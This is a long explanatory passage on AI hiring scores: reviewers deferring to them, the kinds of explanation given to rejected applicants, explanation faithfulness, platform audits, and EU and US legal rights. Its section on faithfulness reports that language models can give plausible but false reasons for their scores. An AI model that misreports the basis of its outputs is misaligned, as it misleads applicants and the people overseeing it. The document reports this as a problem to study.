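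The paper also proves that if the accuracy of both judges stays the same, the expected quality of hires falls as the correlation between their judgments rises, as long as that correlation is no higher than the ratio of the smaller validity to the larger. Its advice to pick whichever of two equally accurate algorithms agrees less with managers therefore holds even for an employer with no interest in diversity. Most employers do something closer to the opposite, because developers usually train screening models on recruiters' past decisions. A score from such a model may reassure a manager because it matches what they already think, which is also why it adds little.

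The formula assumes that the employer has both judgements for every applicant. If the reviewer sees only those who passed the software's screen, they can remove applicants who were wrongly advanced but can't reinstate those who were wrongly rejected. Reviewing rejections too would let them do both, but would take much of the time the software was supposed to save. An employer may still want a person involved for reasons that don't require the reviewer to be more accurate than the score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which human review of an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation, and people may value choosing their own colleagues.

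### Reviewers who defer

A reviewer who sees the score before forming an opinion may adopt it. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who did not know the model's choice agreed with it for 60% of the applicants who had not withdrawn, while screeners who knew the choice agreed 85% of the time. Those who knew apparently dropped more than half of the objections they would otherwise have made, even though no one had told them how the model worked or how well it performed. Agreeing may have been easier because these applicants were going to get an interview anyway.

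The screeners may have been right to defer. Their 1-to-5 ratings of the model's choices had some power to predict who would pass the interview, but added nothing once Cowgill took the model's own score into account. But people who defer to a good model may also defer to a bad one, and then their review offers no protection against its mistakes.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. Norton (2026) highlighted how often people followed the biased recommendations in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The headline is misleading, since Surati and colleagues note that the study did not include HR professionals. The study is good evidence that people can follow a faulty recommendation, but the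 90% figure may not apply to experienced recruiters with their own jobs at stake.

The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in control of their decisions. One who passed along an automated agent's choices "almost blindly" said she was still in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Other recruiters had AI write the marking scheme or summarise the interviews, and one said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If the same errors affect the summary and the score, a recruiter who judges applicants from the summary can disagree with the score and still repeat its mistakes.

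One director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written marking scheme without noticing an item that didn't belong, which led to inappropriate rankings. Reviewers may also get worse at the job if they seldom do it unaided. A junior recruiter said she was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. The interviews can't show how common such lapses are.

An employer can make reviewers less likely to defer to scores by having them record their own rating before they see the score. It can then log every disagreement and compare how the hires turn out. Hoffman and colleagues note that many firms already have the data for a check like theirs. The check needs an outcome the firm cares about, though, and length of stay alone may not be one.

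## What an applicant's request for an explanation can reveal

A rejected applicant may be able to identify a screening error that the recruiter doesn't know about. Suppose the software didn't count her three years of support work because her résumé called it "help desk". She can tell the employer about the mistake if she is told that she lacked support experience, but not if she is told only that other candidates were a better match.

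### Five kinds of answer

An applicant who asks "why was I rejected?" could be asking for several different things. The logistic model described earlier starts from −1 and adds 0.5 for each year of support work and 0.8 for a last job of more than two years. Suppose the support firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.55. Dana has one year of support work and left her last job after 18 months, so her total is −0.5 and her score is 0.38. The firm could truthfully give her any of several answers.

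| What Dana might be asking for | A true answer |
|---|---|
| The factors | Years of support work, and whether your last job lasted more than two years |
| Their weights | 0.5 for each year of support work and 0.8 for a long last job |
| A counterfactual | With two more years of support work, you would have got an interview |
| A comparison | The people we interviewed had four years of support work on average |
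| A justification | Past staff like them were more likely to stay a year, and replacing people is expensive |

A counterfactual explains a decision by identifying a change that would have reversed it, whereas weights explain only the score. Even if Dana knows that a long last job adds 0.8, she can't tell whether that would have been enough unless she also knows the cutoff. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who would have got an interview if the CV had mentioned Python, although other factors mattered more to the score. An applicant who saw only the ranking of factors might work on the wrong one.

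Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use a toy hiring system to define what an explanation adds to a rejection. In each round, a recruiter secretly picks one of three jobs and one of two sexes, and an applicant gets an offer only by matching both. A woman who is rejected for the IT job knows only that the recruiter wanted one of the other five combinations. If she then learns that the recruiter wanted a woman for sales, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. This doesn't help her in the next round, because the recruiter chooses again. An explanation can therefore tell an applicant more about a decision without helping her get a job.

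### What applicants say they want

Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed people who had applied for work in the previous year through FlexCareers, an Australian job platform. Only 29% said the employer had explained why it rejected their application. Of the 74 people who described how they felt about getting no explanation, 60 expressed negative feelings, most often frustration or disappointment. Just over 40% of respondents said they would not apply to the same employer again after an unexplained rejection.

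Survey participants first received an open-ended question about what an explanation should contain. Of the 130 who replied, 53% wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, 27% wanted to know how to improve, and 12% wanted information about other applicants. Thirteen people asked specifically for the truth, honesty or the "real reason".

Respondents then chose which of seven items they would most like. The most common choice, at 39%, was how their profile would need to change. Another 26% chose the main factors the employer had used, and 24% chose the characteristics of the successful applicants. The list did not include a justification of the criteria, so the survey did not measure how many applicants would have wanted one.

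The survey is small and probably unrepresentative. The platform emailed nearly 13,000 people and only 141, about 1%, completed it. Those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Nearly half of the respondents had more than 20 years of work experience. Olckers and colleagues warn against applying the results to other settings. When they asked how much people would pay for their ideal explanation, 44% said they would pay nothing. The comments suggest that many respondents thought the employer already owed them an explanation in return for the work of applying.

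Applicants' preferences matter here because the explanation they choose most often, a counterfactual, helps them more than it helps the employer. Dana can learn from it how to pass next time, but the firm still won't know whether passing has anything to do with resolving customers' problems.

### How a question could expose divergence

For an applicant's question to show that a score diverges from the employer's goals, and for the employer to do something about it, four things have to be true:

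1. The answer names what actually produced the score.
2. Someone can compare that with the employer's real reasons for preferring one applicant to another.
3. The applicant knows something about their own job fit that the score missed.
4. The finding reaches someone who can change the system.

For example, Privacy International tested Talenteria, one of the two recruitment platforms whose scores varied for identical CVs. Talenteria let employers set knockout questions with short written answers. Privacy International asked which coding languages candidates knew and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. Its test candidates replied that they had a good knowledge of code, including Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and of AI coding tools. The software gave this answer one star out of four and marked it "No match".

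The platform's stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. The software had apparently recognised JS as JavaScript, since it did not report JavaScript as missing. But it scored the answer on whether it reproduced the list, so extra knowledge counted as a fault. An employer looking for a programmer is unlikely to prefer one who doesn't know Rust. Privacy International also argued that someone with strong C++ and Rust could pick up Java or C# easily. This argument is weaker, because a firm with an urgent Java project may not want to wait.

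Talenteria replied that knockout questions are generally for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country, not for judging the quality of an answer, which would mean the employer had misused them. Privacy International noted that the set-up page in its free trial did not include this guidance, while Talenteria said that paying customers typically get guidance and product manuals. The score diverges from the employer's goals whoever is at fault, but the reply helps identify the remedy, which is to stop using knockout questions to assess skill.

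The group played both employer and applicant, so it had access to the candidate's knowledge, the employer's likely reasons and the stated reason. It could not test what a real applicant could have found out or challenged. Someone who received only a standard rejection would never have learned that mentioning Rust had counted against them.

### When nobody can answer

An employer may learn something from a request for an explanation even if it can't provide one. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to improve its schools by identifying poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) recounts that Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. Officials couldn't say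 whether the model rewarded good teaching if they didn't know what it rewarded.

People can have good reason to rely on something they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They knew that it worked, and he thinks such evidence is also the right basis for trusting an algorithm. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) replies that doctors could still explain their decision to prescribe aspirin by pointing to its record with similar patients.

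An employer could do the same. The support firm might not be able to trace Dana's score through a neural network, but it could reasonably answer her by showing that applicants with higher scores went on to resolve more problems. An employer that can neither explain the score nor produce such a record doesn't know what it is selecting for. The score may still be good, but nobody at the firm would have noticed if it were bad.

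In its trial of Manatal, the other platform, Privacy International added a requirement to a legal job that candidates speak at least one of the six official languages of the United Nations, which include English. The match score rose from 60% to 70%, although the test CVs listed no language qualifications. The software may have sensibly inferred that someone with an English CV speaks English, or it may have responded to something irrelevant. The platform did not explain the increase, so a recruiter could not tell which.

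### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the score. If the score comes from fixed points or a logistic model, anyone with access to the formula can check this. For a more complex model, developers often use a second program that either varies the inputs to estimate how much each factor contributed or fits a simpler model to imitate the original. Buijsman points out that the simpler model may be easy to understand and still misrepresent the original.

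In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that such after-the-fact methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. In some of the studies they cite, researchers deliberately built discriminatory models, and two of the most popular explanation methods made them appear fair. The survey concerns fairness between groups, but explanations that can miss a model's reliance on race can also miss its reliance on other features, such as a résumé template.

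Counterfactuals avoid part of this problem. If changing one fact and running the model again changes the decision, the counterfactual is true, even if nobody understands the model's calculation. Buijsman accepts that counterfactuals correctly describe part of a model's behaviour, though they don't make the whole model transparent.

Language models make faithfulness harder to judge because they can write a convincing reason for almost any score. The model produces both the score and the reason by continuing a text, so there is no guarantee that one led to the other. Even if the model writes out its reasoning first, the score may also depend on things that the reasoning leaves out. Some of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested gave false reasons of this kind.

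Both platforms that Privacy International tried wrote summaries of how well each candidate matched the job, and the wording varied between identical CVs. One Talenteria summary said a candidate had less than three years of relevant legal experience, below "the 7-year threshold for a higher score", and lacked depth in human rights. The same candidate scored 7 out of 10, above the pass mark of 6 that the group later used. Neither platform explained how such comments became a score. The group did not test whether the stated reasons affected the scores, including for the knockout question.

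An employer or vendor can easily run such a test by adding Java and C# to the answer, or removing Rust, and seeing whether the score changes. The main difficulty is random variation. If repeated scores for the same applicant have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between one score with Java and one without has a standard error of about 14 points, so a single comparison shows almost nothing. With 50 scores of each version, the standard error falls to 2 points, and an effect of 8 points would be clear. A rejected applicant can't apply 100 times, so the employer or an outside auditor would have to run the test.

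### Several true answers to the same question

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out the part that matters. The table showed Dana that two more years of support work would have got her an interview. It didn't show that she would also have got one if her last job had lasted more than two years, which would have raised her score to 0.57. Both counterfactuals are true, and neither includes an unnecessary change.

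The two answers would prompt different reactions. Few people would question a firm that says it prefers experienced support staff. If the firm instead cites the length of Dana's last job, she can reply that her employer closed, and a manager may start to wonder whether job length is a good measure of skill at resolving complaints. The first answer is also true, but a firm that always gave it would never have this conversation.

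Whoever provides an explanation usually chooses which one to give. Greene and colleagues imagine a platform that sells advertising space next to explanations, so that someone rejected for lacking Python sees an advert for a Python course. They suggest this could make explanations much more common, but warn that employers might choose whichever true explanation attracted the highest bids, or add unnecessary factors to it. Even without advertising, an employer has a motive to choose the explanation least likely to cause an argument.

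Reporting every possible counterfactual is practical for Dana's score, which has two factors. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are 190 ways to change two of them and 1,140 ways to change three, so somebody has to decide which explanations are worth giving.

### Explaining the part in dispute

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses how to make that decision when the person who builds a model (the agent) and the person who oversees it (the principal) want different things. In one example, the agent is a hiring manager who builds a screening score, and the principal is the company. The model is too complex for the company to examine in full, so it sees only an explanation of how the scores vary with a few chosen factors. The company can set conditions for this explanation, but the manager controls everything the explanation leaves out.

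Most explanation tools choose the factors that best summarise the model's behaviour. Suppose the manager's score is

score = 50 + 20 × degree − 20 × gap

where "degree" is 1 for applicants with a college degree and "gap" is 1 for those with a gap in their employment. Half of the applicants have a degree and a fifth have a gap, and the two are unrelated. If the explanation has room for one factor, degree gives the better summary, because it accounts for 61% of the variance in scores. The company reads that a degree adds 20 points, agrees with that, and approves the model. If it thinks that gaps are irrelevant to the work, it has just approved a 20-point penalty that it would have rejected.

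An explanation in terms of gaps would be a worse summary of the model, but it would show the company the penalty. The company could then require that applicants with and without gaps get the same average score. The manager could not meet this requirement by penalising something closely associated with gaps instead, because the explanation describes the final scores, whichever facts went into them.

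Blattner and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Let f be the score the agent would choose and g the score the principal would choose. The best summary uses the factors that predict f with the smallest average squared error, while the best explanation for the principal uses the factors that do the same for the disagreement, f − g. Blattner and colleagues also show that, in their framework, it is worthwhile for the principal to insist on a simple model it can understand completely only if f − g is harder to describe with a few factors than g is.

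They tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files. The lender predicted repayment from 518 variables and approved anyone whose predicted chance was at least 85%. A regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants, and could see an explanation with only five factors. The gap in the table is the approval rate for non-minority applicants minus the rate for minority applicants.

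| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with no conditions | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, with five factors | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with conditions on the best summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with conditions on the targeted explanation | about 0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation nearly eliminated the gap, and the model's predictions were still better than the simple model's. In a second test, where the regulator wanted accurate predictions for a recession, the choice of explanation made little difference. The error was 0.1555 with the targeted explanation and 0.1564 with the summary, compared with 0.1778 with no conditions.

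These results come from lending, and they assume that the explanation is accurate and that the regulator can enforce its conditions. Neither is true of most answers to job applicants, but the basic lesson still applies to hiring. An employer that asks a vendor for "the most important factors" may get an accurate list that omits the one it should worry about, so it should ask about any factor it suspects. It first needs a reason for suspicion, which applicants' complaints could provide.

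### Recognising a bad reason

Someone still has to judge whether the reason given is a good one. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to a person who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knew this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

Buijsman answers that people can often evaluate a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well or braked for a good reason, but couldn't write rules for driving. Likewise, a manager who couldn't write a formula for a good programmer can still see that knowing Rust shouldn't count against an applicant.

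This reply works best for obvious mistakes. A model may also use a real pattern that makes no sense to anyone. A manager who dismissed it might make the score worse, just as managers who overruled the job test in Hoffman and colleagues' study seem to have made worse hires. A strange reason is grounds for checking the score against job performance, but it doesn't prove that the score diverges from the employer's goals.

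Applicants are often less able than managers to judge a reason. Vredenburgh gives the example of employers that use credit scores as a proxy for trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that her credit score led to her rejection is unlikely to know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are doubtful evidence of how people behave at work. She would need to know the employer's reason for using credit scores before she could dispute it.

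Explanations can also teach applicants to game the score. After reading the explanation of the knockout question, a candidate could pass by naming the five listed languages and leaving out Rust. An employer that notices this learns that the question is a poor test of skill, because people can pass it by hiding a skill. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what generally causes the result the institution wants, but not which proxies it uses, so that they work on those causes. The support firm could tell applicants that experience of calming angry customers helps people do the job. This would reduce gaming, but Dana would not learn whether her score reflected that experience.

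### Who asks and who doesn't

Rejected applicants have an interest in believing that the employer was wrong. In the earlier example of a score with a validity of 0.4, the support firm rejected 900 people, including 73 of the 100 best workers in the pool. If all 900 complained, about 8% of the complaints would come from those 73. If those 73 were twice as likely to complain as the others, their share would be only 15%. A complaint alone is weak evidence that the firm has missed an excellent worker.

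The facts in a complaint can be much better evidence than the complaint itself. A recruiter can check in a minute whether an applicant's résumé mentions three years on a help desk, or a licence that the software failed to read, and the answer doesn't depend on the applicant's self-opinion. Claims such as "I am a fast learner" are harder to verify and give an employer less reason to reopen a decision.

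Requests for explanations can reveal wrongly rejected applicants but will almost never reveal wrongly advanced ones, because people rarely ask about a mistake that benefits them. For example, applicants whose résumé template raised their scores by two standard deviations would not have asked why they did so well. Performance records have the opposite limitation because they cover only people who were hired, so an employer that used both would have some evidence about each kind of error. It could also produce explanations of why it advanced applicants, as some computer scientists have proposed, and ask its managers whether those reasons look right.

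A single request may look like an ordinary grievance even if 50 similar ones would reveal a fault. Kyle Behm, whose repeated rejections were described earlier, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be evidence of discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh observes that most people in Behm's position would not have had a father who could do this. She proposes experts whose help would be free and who would act as a "collecting point" for many people's complaints, looking for patterns that no individual could see.

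An employer could do this for its own benefit. Suppose 60 rejected applicants tell the support firm that the software ignored their help desk experience, and a check of their résumés confirms it. The firm still doesn't know whether such people do the job well, so it hires 25 of them at random. They resolve an average of 18 problems a day. The firm would have expected about 14.6 from the rejected applicants as a whole, and the standard error for an average of 25 people is about 1, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The other hires average 18.5, too close to tell which group is better. The firm has good evidence that its score was too low for people with this experience.

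Applicants' complaints can help only if they reach somebody who can act on them. A recruiter who answers applicants' emails may have no access to the scoring rules, and the vendor that wrote the rules may never hear from applicants. In *Hiring and AI*, Stoyanovich proposes two labels modeled on food nutrition labels. The first would show applicants the hiring criteria before they apply, and the second would tell rejected applicants where they fell short or compared badly with others. Managers would also see these factors and could decide whether to change them.

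### Asking for a justification of the whole system

An explanation of one decision cannot reveal a fault in the choice of what to predict. Dana could receive a complete and faithful account of her score, with both counterfactuals, and never discover that the firm's strongest problem-solvers are the most likely to leave within a year. To find that out, someone has to ask why the firm predicts whether applicants will stay.

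Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanations that would cover an applicant's request. She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and challenge mistakes in how others apply them. This interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people and that they can't realistically avoid. To plan, people need a causal explanation, which tells them what they generally have to do to get a result. To influence rules and challenge mistakes, they need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the reasons for it.

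Vredenburgh argues that a general description of the rules is often enough, in reply to the objection that simple explanations may be useless and detailed ones too expensive to provide for everyone. The Australian government once used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Many recipients had seasonal or irregular work, so the averaging made it look as if they had earned too much in the weeks when they were claiming. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see the mistake and contest their debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

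Publishing the rule "we prefer people who are likely to stay a year" could help the support firm in the same way, and its own team leaders might be the first to object. Vredenburgh does not claim that every employer must explain every rejection. She treats a single job application as lower-stakes than a credit decision, and leaves open how much fairness requires in the labour market.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes a stronger case against relying on individual explanations. She lists five things that an institution could justify:

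- the decision in a particular case
- the rule that produced it
- the quantity the system tries to optimise
- how, and how well, developers trained it to do so
- its effects on society

Counterfactuals and technical disclosures deal with the particular decision and the rule, but Pamuk thinks the other three need justifying most. She also objects that a counterfactual attributes the rejection to the applicant's shortcomings and invites people to change themselves to suit a system they have no way to question.

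Pamuk writes about governments, which have to answer to their citizens. Private employers don't have to answer to applicants in that way, and Creel and Hellman deny that employers owe applicants an efficient selection method. But an employer's owners have reason to want these questions answered, because a badly chosen target costs them money. Any answer needs evidence, since a firm can sincerely justify a preference for experienced staff and still be wrong about whether experience helps.

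### Cases that led to a correction

Published cases in which an applicant's question led an employer to correct its scoring appear to be rare. There may be unpublished cases, since employers have little reason to publicise such corrections. Most applicants who get no explanation have no obvious way to pursue the matter.

Estée Lauder told three make-up artists to reapply for their own jobs through an automated video interview, using software from Hirevue, and then made them redundant. City AM's *Estée Lauder settles with former staff over algorithm redundancies* reports that they received no explanation of why they had failed. They challenged the decision and reached a settlement, which left open whether the software had assessed them badly. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022), Estée Lauder said the technology accounted for only 1% of its decision. If so,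 even with a perfect explanation of their interview scores, the women would have learned almost nothing about why they lost their jobs.

The closest thing to a documented correction comes from Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments. In December 2020 it advertised mid-level posts and received about 18,000 applications. An outside firm ran the selection, using psychometric tests, questionnaires and recorded video answers, with AI-assisted and automated scoring. The agency promoted 747 public servants. Government News reports that the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews such decisions, then received 279 requests for review and overturned 11 promotions. The Commissioner concluded that the process had not always identified the best candidates, which was its main aim.

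These applicants asked for a review rather than an explanation, but the review had much of what a useful explanation requires. An independent committee compared the outcome with the qualities the job was supposed to need and could reverse the decision. A successful review overturned someone else's promotion, so it could also expose applicants who had been wrongly promoted. Because one office handled all the requests, its staff could see that they came from the same recruitment round. The Commissioner, Linda Waugh, told Riotact that the review scheme had proved able to detect unintentional problems in new selection processes, often ones involving AI and automation.

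The 11 decisions were among 12 that the Commissioner's office overturned in 2021–22, only 4.46% of the promotion decisions it reviewed, according to The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process*. In 2024–25 it overturned 11 of 355, or 3%, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*. With so few cases, the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. The committees also judged merit from the evidence available at the time, so nobody knows whether the people they preferred went on to do the job better.

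The Merit Protection Commissioner's *AI assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* (2022) states that agencies remain accountable for decisions made with AI. Agencies must now be able to show that a tool effectively assesses candidates against criteria relevant to the position, and those criteria must reflect qualities that the work genuinely requires. A rejected applicant could rarely obtain this kind of justification alone.

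## Legal rights to an explanation and what they have produced

A rejected applicant may have a legal right to an answer even if the employer ignores her. Some laws entitle her only to notice that the employer uses software, while others entitle her to an accurate explanation of her own score. Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect privacy or prevent discrimination, and none entitles her to evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.

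### The European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets applicants ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them and, if software alone made a decision, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. An employer may let software decide alone in these cases only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly agreed.

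In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and added that lenders made the decisions. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender doesn't know how the agency computes it and the agency doesn't make the loan. On a narrow reading of the law, an employer could similarly avoid explaining its software by having a recruiter approve every rejection, but the Court's reasoning counts against that reading.

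The Court's reasoning probably extends to hiring when recruiters nearly always follow the score. It may not help an applicant whose recruiter reads every application and often disagrees with the software. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the ruling to apply. A job applicant would usually send her request to the employer, because the GDPR places these duties on whoever decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that scores applicants on an employer's instructions normally only processes data on the employer's behalf, whereas SCHUFA ran its scoring as its own business.

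In February 2025 the Court explained what a meaningful answer contains. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

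"Actually applied" appears to rule out a merely plausible explanation that a language model writes after it has produced the score. However, an accurate explanation of the scoring can still leave out job fit. Dana could check whether the support firm had counted her experience correctly, but the firm would not have to show that experience makes anyone better at the job.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on "high-risk" AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. These systems include software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she thinks only that the software underrated her, she would have to connect her complaint to one of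 these, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for hiring software (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Whether this also delays Article 86 is open to argument. The delay the European Commission originally proposed covers the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading applicants have had the right since August. But the delayed chapter also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so an employer could argue that no hiring software counts as high-risk yet.

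The amendment does delay a duty more relevant to job fit. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to state in their instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. An employer could use this information to find out what a product predicts. However, a vendor whose model imitates recruiters could still truthfully report that it imitates them accurately. Article 86 also doesn't entitle applicants to see the accuracy figures.

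### A match score as a consumer report

US federal law gives rejected applicants no general right to an explanation. Two job seekers are trying to obtain something similar under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software vendor whose customers, they say, include Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks. One of the two, Erin Kistler, has about 19 years' experience in product and project management and had applied to several companies that use Eightfold's software without getting an interview. The National Law Review quotes her telling the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues".

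*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Eightfold's engineers describe the score as ranking people by "likelihood of success". The complaint argues that the score is a consumer report. The Act's definition of that term includes information about someone's personal characteristics if a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information supplies it to others for employment decisions.

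If the court agrees, employers will need an applicant's written permission before they obtain a score. They will also have to give her a copy of the report and a description of her rights before they reject her based on it. Eightfold would have to disclose the information it holds and its sources on request, and investigate any information she disputes.

Eightfold replies that the Act doesn't cover software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen sees arguments on both sides in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The score may look like an employer's internal tool if most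 of the data comes from the employer, but courts have long treated reports containing opinions about a person as consumer reports, and some predictive reports have qualified too.

Federal guidance from 2024 supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (Epstein Becker Green, 2026), from another law firm, notes that the withdrawal did not change the Act itself. The judge heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled about a month later. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open on 1 October.

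A right to dispute data would expose factual errors, such as a job held by someone else with the same name or three years on a help desk that the software missed. It would be much less useful against an inference. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the platform labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert", and it is hard to see what document would prove an applicant isn't an introvert. The Act also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when it answers a request for someone's file, so applicants might have to get the score from the employer's copy of the report.

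The right would help even less with a badly chosen label. Kistler and Bhaumik quote marketing material in which Eightfold says it trains the score on real outcomes, "such as data indicating which candidates got interviews, offers, or hires". If those are the main labels, a score sold as the likelihood of success partly predicts what recruiters will do. According to the complaint, the software also compares applicants with high-performing employees, so performance may also affect the score. Another factor is "hireability", the chance that the candidate would join a company like the one hiring. As with Maya and Tom, this could lower the score of a strong candidate whom other employers want. If every fact about her were correct, she would have no error to dispute.

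### What the Workday case has revealed

Applicants often can't tell whether software scored them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, more than 15,000 people have joined a claim that the vendor's screening tools discriminate by age. Members of the group must show that the tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence the tools did this to the overwhelming majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

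According to Workday's filings, one of the tools compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the tools and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had enabled at least one tool and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both groups. This shows how little an applicant can infer from a rejection about whether the employer used the tools. It doesn't show that the tools had no effect, because people who join such a case have mostly been rejected. Workday is the defendant, and the court has made no finding on these arguments.

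In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that bias tests prepared at the direction of Workday's lawyers can stay confidential but that the underlying data on how the tools perform cannot, according to Epstein Becker Green. The plaintiffs could therefore learn more about the scores than any individual applicant could by asking. But they are looking for differences between groups, and the data may not include how the people hired later performed in their jobs.

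In June the court allowed a claim that the tools penalise employment gaps which correlate with medical leave, and so treat such gaps as a proxy for disability. The plaintiff still has to prove this. If the plaintiff succeeds, the case may depend on whether a gap is evidence of a person's ability to do the job, a question that employers who filter on gaps have seldom had to answer.

### City and state laws

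Several American cities and states go further than federal law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules that take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027, and Mills and Epstein Becker Green describe those in New York City and Connecticut. In each case, applicants have rights against the employer rather than the vendor.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What an applicant can get | What it could reveal |
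|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Notice ten business days before the employer uses the tool, and the published results of a yearly bias audit | How often each group passes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | After rejection, a plain description of the decision and the software's role, and correction of wrong data | Factual errors |
| California, privacy regulations | Start 1 January 2027 | How the tool processed her data, what it produced and how the employer used it | The factors behind her score |
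| Connecticut, SB 5 | Notices start 1 October 2027 | The product's name, the kinds of data it uses and how it will assess them | That a score exists, and roughly what goes into it |

New York's law had little effect at first. A state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Mills (2026) reported in late November, in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, that the city began investigating employers on its own initiative in January 2026 and has since issued its first real fines. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026).

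Colorado's law covers software that has more than a trivial influence on a decision. The employer has 30 days to describe an adverse decision, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider it, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so applicants can't sue under it. Zweifel-Keegan points out that applicants can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could make the support firm count her three years on a help desk, but she couldn't correct its prediction that she would leave within a year. The law may take effect late, because Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued over an earlier version, can ask a court to block this one once the state has adopted its final rules.

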